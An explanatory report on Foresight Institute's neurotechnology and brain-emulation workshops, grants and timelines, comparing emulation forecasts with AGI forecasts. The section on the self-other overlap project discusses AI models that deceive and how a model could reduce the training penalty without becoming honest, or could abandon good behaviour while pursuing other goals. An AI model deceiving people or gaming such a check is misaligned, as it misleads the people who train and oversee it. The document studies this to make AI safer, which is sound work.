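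### Growing a brain from one cell

Roman Bauer of the University of Surrey had a grant to simulate how a mature brain develops from a single precursor cell, instead of scanning an adult brain. In 2023 he explained that computers can already simulate a network with as many neurons as a human brain, but nobody knows how to specify such a network accurately. Growing the network in software would avoid that problem.

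His group uses BioDynaMo, an open-source program that simulates each cell as an agent with its own rules. A cell may divide, move, extend a fibre or connect to a neighbour, depending on its genes and surroundings. Researchers can compare the resulting tissue with real tissue and adjust the rules. At the time of the talk, the program could not spread a simulation over many computers, which it would probably have to do to simulate anything close to a human brain.

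The main advantage is that the instructions are short. The human genome contains about 750 megabytes of information, while a list of the synapses in an adult brain would take up petabytes. The genome is therefore too small to specify every synapse. Chance and experience determine the rest, which is why identical twins have different memories.

Bauer hoped to start with a standard "blueprint" brain and adjust it to match an individual, using data such as EEG, which records electrical activity through the scalp. EEG might help match large-scale rhythms, but it is too coarse to recover what someone has learned.

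Even complete success would therefore produce something closer to a newborn than a copy of an adult. It might have human instincts, but someone would have to raise it, and nobody could know its adult values in advance. Simulated growth looks more useful for producing realistic test tissue, as the Neural Pretty-Printer group had wanted, or for filling small gaps in a scan.

### Measuring every neuron in a worm

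The seed grant for *C. elegans* went to the Complete Neuronal Input-Output Functions Project, which aimed to control and measure how every neuron in the worm responds to its inputs. One group would speed up electrical recording, another would collect molecular data and a third would combine both in computer models.

This grant addresses structure-to-function translation more directly than any of the others. If researchers know both which molecules a neuron contains and how it responds, they can try to learn how the two are related and then predict the responses of a neuron they have only scanned. Activating one neuron and observing the others would also detect signals that travel outside synapses, which Bentley thought a wiring diagram would miss.

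The simplest version is manageable because the worm has only 302 neurons, which gives 90,902 ways to choose one neuron to activate and another to observe. But neurons combine their inputs, so their response to two signals together may not be the sum of their responses to each. A neuron with 20 inputs, each either on or off, has more than a million possible input patterns, even ignoring the strength and timing of the signals. Nobody can test them all, so the project would have to fit a model to a sample of the patterns and check its predictions on the others, in line with Koene's advice to hold back data for testing.

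Foresight says that understanding how brains compute will help people build more predictable and controllable AI. It might, but critics of emulation research worry most about this kind of knowledge. The danger is probably small with worms, and larger if the same methods work in mammals.

Another grant is for recording brain activity in mammals, whose brains are too opaque to image throughout. The applicants planned to develop silicon nanoparticles that would make living brain tissue scatter much less light, so that microscopes could see deeper into it. This would help lo-fi emulation, which is short of data. The particles would have to be extremely safe for human use, because they would go into a living brain.

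### Making a model treat others like itself

The self-other overlap project works directly on AI models. Its applicants wanted a model's internal representations to be similar when it reasons about itself and when it reasons about others. They hypothesized that this would reduce deception and that the method would apply to both language models and agents trained by reinforcement learning.

The reasoning is that a deceiver has to keep two accounts of a situation, one that it believes and one that it wants somebody else to believe. If a model uses much the same representations for itself and for others, keeping those accounts apart should be harder. The 2024 workshop distinguished sharing another person's state of mind from merely understanding it, and this approach is closer to sharing.

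A simple way to train for overlap is to give the model pairs of inputs that differ only in whom they are about, such as "you need the key" and "Maria needs the key", and penalise the difference in its internal activity:

**overlap penalty = average of (activity for "you" − activity for "Maria")²**

Training would have to balance this penalty against ordinary performance, because a model needs to distinguish itself from other people for many harmless purposes, such as teaching. If the overlap went too far, the model might treat Maria as if she already had its information and leave out the explanation she needs. Some deception might also survive as long as the model can represent other people's ignorance, so the method has to remove the harmful distinctions while keeping the useful ones. It is unclear whether the penalty can do this.

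The network could also reduce the penalty without becoming more honest. If the training compares activity in only one part of the network, the network may learn to store the difference between itself and Maria in another part. Or it may learn to treat the two alike only in sentences that resemble the training pairs.

A convincing experiment would therefore train a model on one kind of situation and test for deception in very different ones, including some where lying is advantageous. It should also compare the method with simply training the model on honest answers, because if both worked equally well, the overlap would add nothing.

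The applicants did not expect overlap alone to be sufficient. They hoped to combine it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. RLHF makes a model behave well in familiar situations. Honesty and a general pressure toward coherence would then make the model's values more likely to match human ones. Coherence is the weakest part of this argument, because a model that behaves well in training but has other goals could become more coherent by giving up the good behaviour.

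### What kind of work Foresight paid for

The other two grants were for reports, one of them on emulation at human scale. The second report would assess whether BCIs could, within five years, help people oversee advanced AI and intervene faster, and would recommend further research. The table sorts all eight grants by what the work itself would produce.

| Type of work | Projects |
|---|---|
| Advancing emulation | Expansion X-ray microscopy; rodent behaviour clones; growing a simulated brain; input-output functions in *C. elegans*; nanoparticles for imaging living brains |
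| Using neuroscience to shape AI | Self-other overlap |
| Scoping the field | Report on human-scale emulation; review of BCIs for AI safety |

Going by the applicants' own descriptions, more projects would belong in the second row. Collins's application mentions AI design but not emulation, and Mitelut's work on what animals value could contribute to alignment without producing a clone. But both projects would need much more research before an AI developer could use the results. Self-other overlap is the only one of the eight that a developer could try on an existing model without waiting for better neuroscience.

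## The 2025 workshop: large-scale brain mapping and models trained on brain data

Most of Foresight's grantees needed better measurements of brains before their work could help AI safety, and how to get them was a major subject of the institute's next workshop, in San Francisco on 11 and 12 October 2025. Both dates appear in *Technologies for Stimulating and Simulating the Brain*, a web page that seems to copy Foresight's description of one of the talks. *Neurotech Glow Walk at the Ferry Building*, an invitation to a social event the night before the workshop, confirms the 11 October start.

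According to Foresight Institute's *Neurotechnology Workshop*, the meeting had 60 places. After short talks, participants formed working groups and presented project proposals. These were eligible for grants from Foresight and support from other funders at the workshop, so a good proposal could win far more than the $3,000 first prize of 2023. Under the Chatham House rule, participants could repeat what they heard but not identify who said it.

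Foresight recorded some of the talks and posted the videos with titles but no abstracts or transcripts. In *Neurotechnology Workshop 2025*, Duettmann announced the winning groups on video, but the accompanying page does not list them. Foresight also lists no written report or cost table like the ones from 2024, so it is unclear whether participants still thought a hi-fi human emulation would take about ten years and cost $2–4 billion.

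The Foresight Institute published 18 talk titles for the workshop. Two are about simulating or emulating whole brains, several are about brain-computer interfaces, and only one mentions AI safety. The best written evidence for the technical claims is what the speakers published elsewhere.

### Boyden's plan to start with a worm

Ed Boyden, an MIT neuroscientist who helped invent expansion microscopy, gave a talk called *The Technological Path to Whole Brain Simulation*. His plan was probably close to the one in *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (Boyden and Körding, 2025), which was published nine days after the workshop began.

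Boyden and Körding argue that neuroscientists usually observe an effect and then test a hypothesis about it. The brain has hundreds of regions, thousands of cell types and perhaps millions of kinds of molecule, so most hypotheses are wrong. Chip designers have an easier job because they can simulate a whole processor from transistors they already understand. Boyden and Körding want to simulate brains from neurons in the same way, but transistors come in only a few types, while each neuron has many parameters that somebody has to measure.

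They would start with *C. elegans*:

1. Use light to activate a neuron in a living worm, record how the rest of the nervous system responds, and repeat this for every neuron.
2. Preserve the same worm, expand it, and map its wiring and molecules.
3. Do this with many worms, and learn how a neuron's molecules determine its responses.
4. Change something in the model, such as removing an ion channel, and check the prediction against a worm with the same change.

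The first step is much like the worm project that Foresight's seed grant supported. The second would fix a weakness in the existing data, which come from different worms, so nobody can match one animal's wiring to its own activity. The fourth is a good test because, as Sandberg had warned in 2023, a model with many parameters can fit old recordings without being right. A wrong model is less likely to predict the effect of a change that was not in its training data.

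Activating neurons individually would take too long in a large brain. Suppose each activation takes one minute and the laboratory can record all the other neurons at once. The worm's 302 neurons would take five hours. A larval zebrafish has roughly 100,000 neurons and would take 69 days, by which time it would no longer be a larva. A mouse would take 133 years. Activating groups of neurons would be quicker, but researchers would then have to work out which neuron caused which response.

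Boyden and Körding give no budget or timetable, but they expect it to take a long time to reach larger brains. In an interview with ZNZ News, *Tools for analyzing, repairing, and simulating brains* (2025), a scientist who is evidently Boyden says he hopes to simulate a worm or fish brain within three years, but that funding is hard to find.

Earlier forecasts about the worm were wrong. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* (2025) quotes Dalrymple, who wrote in 2011 that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020. He gave up his own worm project in 2012. OpenWorm, a project to simulate the whole animal, has made little progress in ten years because it lacks data. Tools have improved since 2011, so Boyden has better reasons for optimism than Dalrymple did, but three years is still ambitious.

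The main purpose of this research is to understand brains and cure brain diseases. Boyden and Körding also hope that circuits from the worm model will inspire new AI designs. Critics of emulation research fear this kind of spillover.

### Faster maps

Bobby Kasthuri of the University of Chicago spoke on "Industrial Scale Brain Mapping". In a later Foresight seminar, *Mapping the Brain's Wiring Diagram at Industrial Scale*, he said that a technique called NeuroPEEM images brain tissue more than 300 times faster and more cheaply than existing methods. In PEEM, or photoelectron emission microscopy, light knocks electrons out of the surface of a thin slice, and lenses form an image from all of them at once, whereas a scanning electron microscope has to move its beam from point to point.

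Kasthuri runs Meridian Neuro, the company commercialising NeuroPEEM. He doesn't specify in his seminar abstract which existing methods he means. If NeuroPEEM were 300 times faster than the Princeton microscopes in Collins and colleagues' comparison, one machine could image a mouse brain in less than six months instead of 140 years. Imaging a human brain in ten years would take about 112 machines instead of 33,000. NeuroPEEM's advantage over the Princeton microscopes is probably smaller than 300-fold, since they were the fastest in the comparison.

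Cheaper imaging alone would barely change the price of a connectome. Wellcome estimates that a mouse connectome would cost $8–22 billion, of which imaging accounts for $300 million. Most of the money would pay people to correct the tracing. Cutting the imaging cost by a factor of 300 would save $299 million, or 1–4% of the total.

PRISM, a method from Andrew Payne's team, could save more of that money. It gives neurons different combinations of protein tags, which makes them easier to trace. Payne intends to scale it up from small brains to mice and eventually people. His talk was titled "What's Possible in Brain Circuit Mapping in 5 Years", and E11 Bio's target for a mouse connectome was also five years.

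If PRISM scaled up tenfold each year, as Payne planned, it would go from a whole mouse brain to a human one in about three and a half years. It would take eight years to reach a human brain from the tiny piece of tissue in the published experiment.

PRISM faces two more problems in people. With 18 tags, about 330,000 human neurons would share each combination, compared with 270 in a mouse. Each new tag doubles the number of combinations, so about 29 tags would make the human brain as easy to sort as the mouse brain is with 18. The harder problem is that a donor would need the treatment before death. Viruses carry the tags into the brain, as Core Memory's *We Shall Finally Map the Brain* explains, and the neurons have to be alive to make the tag proteins. NeuroPEEM might avoid this problem, but it would be hard to combine with PRISM because laboratories read PRISM's tags with light microscopes.

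### Predicting what an animal does next

Ann Kennedy of Scripps Research and Talmo Pereira of the Salk Institute spoke about modelling behaviour. Kennedy's talk was titled "Behavior Policy Distillation through Forecasting". In machine learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions, and distillation means training a model to reproduce what another system does. The title suggests a model that learns an animal's policy by predicting its next action, much like the clones Mitelut wanted to build. The title of Pereira's talk, "Quantifying and Modeling Behavior to Understand the Brain", puts more emphasis on using such models to study the brain.

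Forecasts of behaviour can look better than they are, because an animal usually continues what it's doing. If a mouse changes its behaviour every five seconds and a model makes ten predictions a second, the model can score 98% by always predicting no change. The important test is whether it can predict the changes.

Ann Kennedy has studied how the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain, regulates survival behaviours, according to the Foresight Institute's *Ann Kennedy*. These behaviours are more closely tied to an animal's motives than its gait is, so they would be a better test of whether a lo-fi model had captured what the animal wants.

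### Training AI on brain data

Brain-data-based AI is AI trained or adjusted on recordings of brains, whether or not it emulates anyone. One talk, "NeuroAI for AI Safety: Opportunities & Roadblocks", was named after the 2024 roadmap by Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues. Mineault, Payne and Andreas Tolias of Stanford all worked on that roadmap and presented at the workshop. The roadmap describes training on brain data as one of several ways neuroscience could help AI safety, along with basing AI designs on the brain and developing better methods for inspecting AI systems.

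As in the argument for lo-fi emulation, the hope is that a model that has to match brain activity as well as behaviour will be safer. But the recordings may not contain whatever makes people safe.

*Scaling Next-Brain-Token Prediction for MEG* (Csaky, 2026) describes a model trained on brain recordings. Richard Csaky attended the workshop, and Foresight funded the whole project through its AI safety program. He used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's faint magnetic fields from outside the head. Software converted each recording into the activity of 68 brain regions, sampled 100 times a second, then compressed each second's 6,800 numbers into 400 tokens. Csaky trained a model with 336 million parameters to predict the next token, using 420 hours of recordings, or about 600 million tokens. Training the compressor and the model took less than a day on one high-end chip.

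Csaky then gave the model a minute of brain activity from a dataset it hadn't been trained on and had it generate the next four minutes. He did this for 146 recordings of people listening, reading or resting. The generated activity mostly stayed within the normal range for real recordings, but gradually drifted away from it.

He also tested whether the output suited the particular recording. For each one, he compared the real continuation with what the model generated from the correct minute and with what it generated from another recording of the same task. One measure was how strongly different brain regions varied together:

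**advantage = distance from the real continuation using the wrong prompt − distance using the correct prompt**

A positive number means that the correct prompt helped. These are the median advantages over the full four minutes:

| Task | Recordings | 60-second context | 30-second context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listening | 41 | 0.130 | 0.087 |
| Reading | 34 | 0.096 | 0.050 |
| Resting | 71 | 0.088 | 0.086 |

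The correct prompt also helped on two other measures, although with 30 seconds of context the difference on one of them was no longer significant for reading. The model had picked up something specific to each recording, but that could be a stable feature of the person's brain rhythms, or even the position of their head in the scanner, rather than anything to do with what they were thinking. Csaky didn't test whether the model responded correctly to particular words or sounds.

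He also left out comparisons with other models because he thought there were no good ones. A simple comparison would be to replay the first minute four times. The replay would preserve many of the person's characteristic rhythms, so a useful model should beat it.

The supply of brain recordings will limit how far this approach can grow. Csaky used the three largest public MEG datasets, and at his rate of tokens per hour, a trillion tokens would take about 690,000 hours of recordings, roughly 1,650 times his training set. He suggests that models like his could help with alignment, but his experiments measure only how realistic the generated brain signals are. The abstract for a Csaky seminar lists grounding and more efficient reasoning as the hoped-for benefits of mixing brain tokens with text and images. More efficient reasoning would make an AI more capable whatever its goals.

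In *Steering Transformer Attention with Human EEG*, Short, Basart and Erisken (2026) adjusted Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta, using EEG recordings of people's brain activity as they read. When a language model processes a word, it gives other words in the text different amounts of weight, called attention. Short and colleagues changed those amounts in the model's early layers without retraining it. Claire Short is also listed for Foresight's 2024 workshop.

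In an invented example, a model gives three words weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Doubling the second weight based on the EEG changes them to 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.38, 0.46 and 0.15, so the second word now has the largest weight.

The method raised reading comprehension scores by 0.4–1.4 percentage points. The gain disappeared when Short and colleagues shuffled the EEG or matched it to the wrong words, so the timing of the signal seems to matter. But the EEG may mainly have identified the words that readers find important, in which case eye-tracking or a list of rare words might work just as well.

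Averaging the EEG of several people worked best, so the method probably didn't transfer any individual's values. It also needs recordings of people reading each text, so it can't easily guide a model on text nobody has read.

Both experiments made an artificial system match or use human brain activity, but neither reading comprehension nor the realism of brain signals is a measure of safety. The closest thing to a safety result comes from 2019 research that Csaky cites, in which Li, Tolias and others found that brain data could push image-recognition models towards more robust representations. Robustness makes a vision system harder to fool, and so safer in a car, but it doesn't determine what an AI tries to achieve.

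A direct test would need fairly few resources. Researchers could train one copy of a language model on brain recordings matched to the correct texts and another on the same recordings matched to the wrong texts, then compare how often each copy deceives people or helps with a harmful request. If the two behaved alike, the brain data would have made no difference to safety.

Brain data could also make the safety problem worse. McCay (2026) describes an argument that he and Michael Bain call the neural democratisation of AI. Better neurotechnology would produce better models of the brain, which AI developers could use to build systems that need less data and energy. More companies and countries could then afford to build advanced AI, which would make it harder to regulate. McCay worries about the same efficiency gains that Csaky hopes for. The effects so far are much too small to lower the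 cost of advanced AI, and McCay accepts that neurotechnology may never change AI fundamentally. But if it did, developers would have commercial reasons to use the results whether or not they improved safety.

### Fewer alignment researchers

In 2024 the Foresight Institute described emulation as a way to create "human-aligned software intelligence" and so reduce the risk from unaligned AGI. In 2025 it began its description with medicine, consciousness and human flourishing, then said that neurotechnology may help people collaborate or compete with AI, or show developers how to build more human-like AGI. An early listing still used the title *Whole Brain Emulation Workshop*, but the final title put BCIs first and dropped "for Safe AI".

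The people changed more than the purpose did. Only nine names appear on both years' lists. Sandberg, Koene and Thiergart are among those missing in 2025. This table classifies people by the employer that Foresight lists:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Names listed | 41 | 82 |
| Companies that make BCIs | 1 (2%) | 9 (11%) |
| Organisations with a visible connection to AI safety | 5 (12%) | 2 (2%) |

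The five people in 2024 worked for OpenAI, Open Philanthropy, the Security Level 5 Task Force and AE Studio. The two in 2025 were Diogo de Lucena of AE Studio and Matthew Botvinick of Anthropic. The brain-computer interface companies in 2025 included Neuralink, Synchron and Paradromics, which make brain implants.

The share of people working on alignment clearly fell, although these counts are rough. Foresight may have updated people's employers since, and the table misses people like Mineault, who works on AI safety at a foundation with a different focus. The 2024 list also leaves out some people, such as Tsvi Benson-Tilsen of MIRI, whom Rao places in the enhancement group.

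Researchers at universities, hospitals and scientific institutes made up a little under half of the participants named in 2025, a larger group than those from BCI companies. They were well qualified to judge whether a brain map or an implant would work, but fewer people at the workshop could judge whether it would make AI safer.

Foresight was still interested in brain emulation. The event listing, *Foresight's 2025 Neuro BCI, WBE, & AGI Workshop*, advertised $5 million a year in grants for neurotechnology that supports safe AI, although the grant program divided about that amount among several areas. According to the listing, Foresight also "administers" a $1 million prize for lo-fi emulation. This is the strongest sign that the prize existed, but the listing gives no rules or winner. The suggested topics for a separate event in San Francisco, *Foresight Neuro Salon @ Frontier Tower*, included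 emulated minds as a safer path to superintelligence.

### A shared workshop in 2026

Foresight does not appear to have held a separate neurotechnology workshop in 2026. As of October, Foresight Institute's *Neurotechnology* lists only a broader meeting in the San Francisco Bay Area, which had taken place by late June. Foresight Institute's *AI for Frontier & Meta Science* describes a workshop for about 60 people on three subjects: AI for neuroscience, BCIs and emulation; longevity and molecular nanotechnology; and better tools for science.

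The 2023 workshop was about how brain research could make AI safer, but the 2026 meeting was mainly about how AI could speed up research, including brain research. Its description mentions building "with risks in mind" but not alignment. Participants could stay for several weeks to work at Foresight's Bay Area office, and they could again apply for grants for their projects.

Foresight also runs online neurotechnology seminars, including those by Kasthuri and Csaky. Philip Shiu of Eon Systems, a company working on a model of the fly brain, gave another. Most of the titles are about neuroscience or devices, but some people still argue for using neurotechnology to protect against the danger from AGI. Michael Florea called his seminar "Plan A: How Humanity Can Survive AGI Through Neuroengineering".

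## Emulation timelines against AI timelines in 2026

The plan discussed in Oxfordshire could work only if emulation arrived before AGI, so its supporters needed to know how far away emulation was. The new version of the 2008 roadmap was due at the 2024 workshop, but six people, including Sandberg, Koene and Thiergart, were still planning it then. Rao, a member of the group, lists chapters on success criteria, validation, the main approaches and their timelines, with appendices on subjects from scanning to uses in AGI safety. Two people were to lead the project to make sure it was finished.

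The group does not appear to have published the roadmap. The nearest thing to it is *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, in which a different team (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews the field's progress since 2008. Its acknowledgements include Sandberg but none of the other five. Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* calls the report a roadmap and the first review on this scale in almost 20 years. But the project's own short summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, lists an in-depth technical roadmap among the things a donor could still fund, for $1 million or more.

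This is probably the report on human-scale emulation that Foresight funded. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a web page from Schons's company MxSchons, lists Foresight as one of three funders. According to the page, the project began in November 2024, released a preprint in October 2025 and finished in January 2026. The preprint credits only the Fieldcrest Foundation, so the match is not certain. Two of the preprint's five authors, Zanichelli and Isaak Freeman, were in the hi-fi working group at the 2024 workshop, and a third, Philip Shiu, was in the lo-fi group.

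### What researchers can record, map and simulate

The team spent more than a year interviewing experts, reading the literature and collecting data on five animals. They also scored published brain models from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions. No model did well on all ten, and some dimensions were missing from every model.

Zanichelli and colleagues keep the distinction between simulation and emulation that Sandberg and Bostrom drew in 2008. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary left out, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing. They call a model "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90% of the brain's neurons.

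They did not examine ethics, consciousness or whether an emulation would preserve someone's personality. Their work therefore helps judge when emulation might arrive, but it does not test the claim that an emulation would share human values. The table summarises the progress they describe, with some figures on models from Schons.

| Animal | Neurons | Recorded at once | Wiring map | Example of a model |
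|---|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | About 300 | About half | Complete, from several worms | 136 neurons steer a virtual worm towards a chemical |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | About 80%, once a second | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | A simulated fish and a robot hold their position in moving water |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Most of the brain's volume, but not every neuron separately | Complete | Whole-brain model predicts feeding and grooming circuits |
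| Mouse | About 70 million | About 1 million | One cubic millimetre, or 0.2% of the brain | 50,000 neurons of the visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | Tiny areas, in patients | One cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully checked | 86 billion simple neurons with guessed wiring |

The human model is large, but it is slow and its wiring is only approximate. Researchers at Fudan University ran it in 2024 on 14,000 graphics processors. They estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, five to ten times too few. The model ran at 1/120 of normal speed, so a mind running on it would need four months to do a day's thinking. The emulations assumed in Salamon's argument would run a thousand times faster than people, or 120,000 times faster than this model.

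Hardware is no longer the main obstacle, though. The team concluded that the field is most short of data, especially recordings of living brains. The best optical recordings follow about a million mouse neurons 20 times a second, which gives 20 million readings a second. Schons estimates that recording every neuron properly would take 14 billion readings a second for a mouse and 17.2 trillion for a person. If recording capacity grows fivefold each decade, as the short summary says it has since the 1980s, the wait is:

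**years = 10 × log₅(readings needed ÷ readings possible now)**

This gives about 41 years for the mouse and 85 for a person. Zanichelli and colleagues also report a hundredfold improvement since 2008, and at that faster rate the mouse would take 24 years and the person 50. Both calculations assume that recording keeps improving at a steady rate, but physical limits may stop that improvement well before anyone can record a whole mammalian brain.

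A human emulation in the next 20 years would have to get most of its information from a scan of dead tissue. Researchers can take as long as they need to image preserved tissue, and the cost of tracing each neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. For the fly, software cut human checking from 11.2 hours per neuron in an early reconstruction to 19 minutes.

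But a map is useful for emulation only if researchers can work out from it how the neurons behave, and nobody can yet do this reliably. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a study of the worm in which researchers activated neurons one at a time and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring because some travelled outside synapses, as Bentley had warned in 2023.

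This could also undermine a proposed shortcut for the fly. Only about 0.01% of pairs of fly neurons are connected by synapses, so researchers could make about 10,000 times fewer measurements by ignoring the other pairs. But if the fly uses as much signalling outside synapses as the worm does, they would miss some of the pairs that matter.

### The fly model

The best evidence that a wiring map can predict behaviour comes from the fly. In 2024, Shiu, who now works at Eon Systems, and colleagues published a model with more than 127,400 neurons and 50 million synapses. It covers about 91% of the fly's brain, just enough to count as "whole brain".

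Each model neuron accumulates charge from its inputs, gradually loses it, and fires if the charge gets high enough. The connectome determines which neurons each neuron affects and how many synapses it has with each. Software had already predicted which chemical each neuron releases, and the team used these predictions to decide whether the neuron excites or inhibits its neighbours.

Shiu and his colleagues adjusted only one number to fit the data, the strength of a synapse, which they kept the same throughout the brain. They set it so that firing the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second made a motor neuron for feeding fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. They then activated or silenced other neurons in the model and compared the results with experiments on real flies.

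The model was right in 91% of 164 comparisons. It also predicted that a little-understood group of taste neurons would inhibit feeding, and experiments supported this. The model has only one adjustable parameter, so Sandberg's worry about models with many hardly applies. Its success therefore suggests that the wiring contains much of the necessary information, at least for these circuits.

The score depends on which predictions the team chose to test. If silencing most neurons has no effect on feeding, a model could get many answers right by predicting no effect. Feeding and grooming are also favourable cases because each starts with a clear sensory signal and ends in a clear movement. The model would probably do worse on hunger, sleep or memory, which depend more on the fly's internal state.

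There are good reasons not to call the virtual fly an emulation. Its neurons are silent until something activates them, whereas many real neurons fire spontaneously. It leaves out gap junctions (direct electrical connections between cells) and treats dopamine and serotonin as simple excitatory signals. Schons thinks a viable emulation also needs hormones or similar chemical systems, some non-neuronal cells, and wiring that changes with experience. He says that no existing model has all of these, and that the virtual fly cannot fly, socialise, learn or sing.

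The 2024 model had no body. Eon's 2026 version has one, which is a step towards a complete animal, but realistic movement would be weak evidence that the brain model is correct. Other researchers have built a virtual fly with 67 body segments that walks, makes rapid turns in flight and steers through winding trenches. Its controller is an ordinary artificial neural network, trained partly by rewards and partly by imitating real flies, without a connectome. If a body comes with a controller already trained to walk, the brain model may only have to signal when to start and which way to go.

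You could test this by silencing the same neurons in the virtual fly and in real ones while leaving the body's controller alone. If their behaviour changed in the same ways, that would suggest the brain model was driving the virtual fly's behaviour. You could also scramble the connectome. If the virtual fly still walked to its food, the original wiring contributed little to that behaviour.

### The new cost and time projections

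Success with small animals makes the team hopeful about the next few years. They recommend collecting very detailed data on worms, fish and flies first, to find out which biological details an emulation needs, while engineers make mammalian brain maps affordable. These are the projections from the short summary and from Schons:

| Goal | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Emulating a brain with under a million neurons | Low hundreds of millions of dollars | Possibly within the decade |
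| Mouse connectome | $100 million or more | About five years |
| Mouse emulation | $1 billion or more | Not given |
| Human emulation | $10 billion or more | "In about a decade or more" |

The human figure is at least two and a half times the workshop's $2–4 billion, and it may still be too low. The summary includes a chart in which the cost of mapping falls to about $1 per neuron by 2030. At that price, a human connectome would cost $86 billion. The price would have to fall to about 12 cents per neuron for the map alone to fit into $10 billion, and to 2–5 cents for it to fit into the workshop's budget.

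The date is also less encouraging than it looks, because it describes when governments, charities and companies might form a coalition on the scale of the Human Genome Project, and can easily be read as when the work would start. That reading fits better with Schons's other writing. He used to find the idea absurd, and now thinks a human emulation is likely "in the next few decades" but not in the next few years.

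The number of people available is another limit. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. A $10 billion project would need thousands of specialists, and training them would take years even if the money were available immediately.

### Which would come first

Some AI developers expect to reach their goals much sooner. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sets a target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This is a company's goal for its own product, and such a system would not necessarily count as AGI, though it could speed up the work toward AGI.

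The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, provides some support for a fast timetable. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimate that the length of task AI can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, AI would need about a year and a half to go from tasks that take a skilled person a day to tasks that take a working month. The trend could slow, and doing long tasks in a test is easier than running a research programme.

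*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives a median date for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting competitions. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI, under which a system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

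Those dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The experts' median estimate was an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree by then that AGI exists. If half of that probability falls before 2050, their estimates imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. This figure is approximate because the medians come from different questions.

The next table compares the OpenAI target and the experts' median with the workshops' emulation estimates, counted from the year of each workshop. It also includes Sandberg's much later median.

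| Emulation estimate | Date | Compared with March 2028 | Compared with 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| McIntyre's upload, 5 years from 2023 | 2028 | About the same time | 22 years earlier |
| Lo-fi human, 7 years from 2024 | 2031 | 3 years later | 19 years earlier |
| Hi-fi human, 10 years from 2024 | 2034 | 6 years later | 16 years earlier |
| Hi-fi human, if construction follows the research | 2039 | 11 years later | 11 years earlier |
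| Slow end of the 5–20 year range | 2044 | 16 years later | 6 years earlier |
| Sandberg's median | 2064 | 36 years later | 14 years later |

If the experts are right about AI, emulation would arrive before AGI on every estimate from the workshops. If OpenAI meets its target and AGI follows soon afterwards, AGI would come first on all of them except possibly McIntyre's. His estimate can be set aside because it requires a human upload in less than two years, and the largest piece of mouse brain that anyone has densely mapped is about the size of a grain of sand.

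The table's dates for emulation are optimistic because they count from 2023 or 2024. The workshop's estimates were for projects with billions of dollars, which nobody has provided. Counting from 2027 would move the hi-fi dates to 2037 and 2042, and the slow end of the range to 2047, which is also the superforecasters' median for AGI.

A median forecast is also a poor deadline for a safety plan, because even on the panel's assumptions, half of the probability that AGI comes this century falls before 2050, and some of it before 2037. The Forecasting Research Institute itself says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress in AI.

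Emulation would also have to arrive long enough before AGI to be useful, because the first human emulation would need testing and copies of it would then need time to do research. At normal human speed, a team ready two years before AGI could do two years of work, which might be valuable but is far less than Salamon's four thousand years.

### Whether AI could speed up emulation

Supporters of emulation can reply that AI will shorten their own timetable. Rao reports that the 2024 participants often made this point, and AI has already sped up the tracing of neurons. According to Schons, a Google program called PATHFINDER allows proofreading of about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour. At that rate, a mouse brain would take 7.4 million hours. If these are hours of human work, that is about 3,700 person-years, compared with Wellcome's figure of 100,000.

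That is a large improvement, but checking a human brain would still take about 9 million person-years, so software would have to do nearly all of it. This seems quite possible within ten years, given how quickly the software has improved.

The physical work is harder to speed up. Suppose, as an invented example, that a ten-year project spends four years on analysis and six on preparing tissue, running microscopes and doing experiments with living animals. If AI makes the analysis ten times faster, then:

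**total time = 6 + 4 ÷ 10 = 6.4 years**

Even if the analysis were instant, six years would remain. AI might also design better microscopes or make some of the experiments unnecessary. More money could buy extra machines to run in parallel, but somebody would have to build and test them.

Emulation was supposed to arrive before AI became dangerously capable, but if the project needs an automated researcher to finish on time, it has to wait for much the same technology it was meant to precede. If an automated researcher arrived in March 2028, the project in the example would finish in the second half of 2034. That would help only if AI took more than six years to get from automated research to AGI, or if people deliberately held AI back.

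### Whether a lo-fi model would be enough

A second reply is that safety work doesn't require a complete copy of a brain. A model trained on brain recordings might be good enough, and the 2024 workshop's estimate for a human version was seven years. This is the only route that looks remotely compatible with the fast AI forecasts.

Results from small animals so far suggest that seven years is optimistic. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2024 study that combined recordings from 284 worms and trained several kinds of network to predict the worms' neural activity. The predictions stayed accurate for about 20 seconds. The team extrapolated that extending this to about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

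Those worms had almost identical nervous systems, so data from one could help predict another. People differ much more, so a lo-fi copy of one person would need a great deal of data from that person, although a general model of human brains could supply some of the rest.

It is unclear how much a general model would help. Researchers trained a model on two hours of activity from about 70,000 neurons in one zebrafish and found that pretraining it on data from two other fish did not improve it. That was one early attempt, and the mouse models published in 2025 did transfer to new animals, at least for vision.

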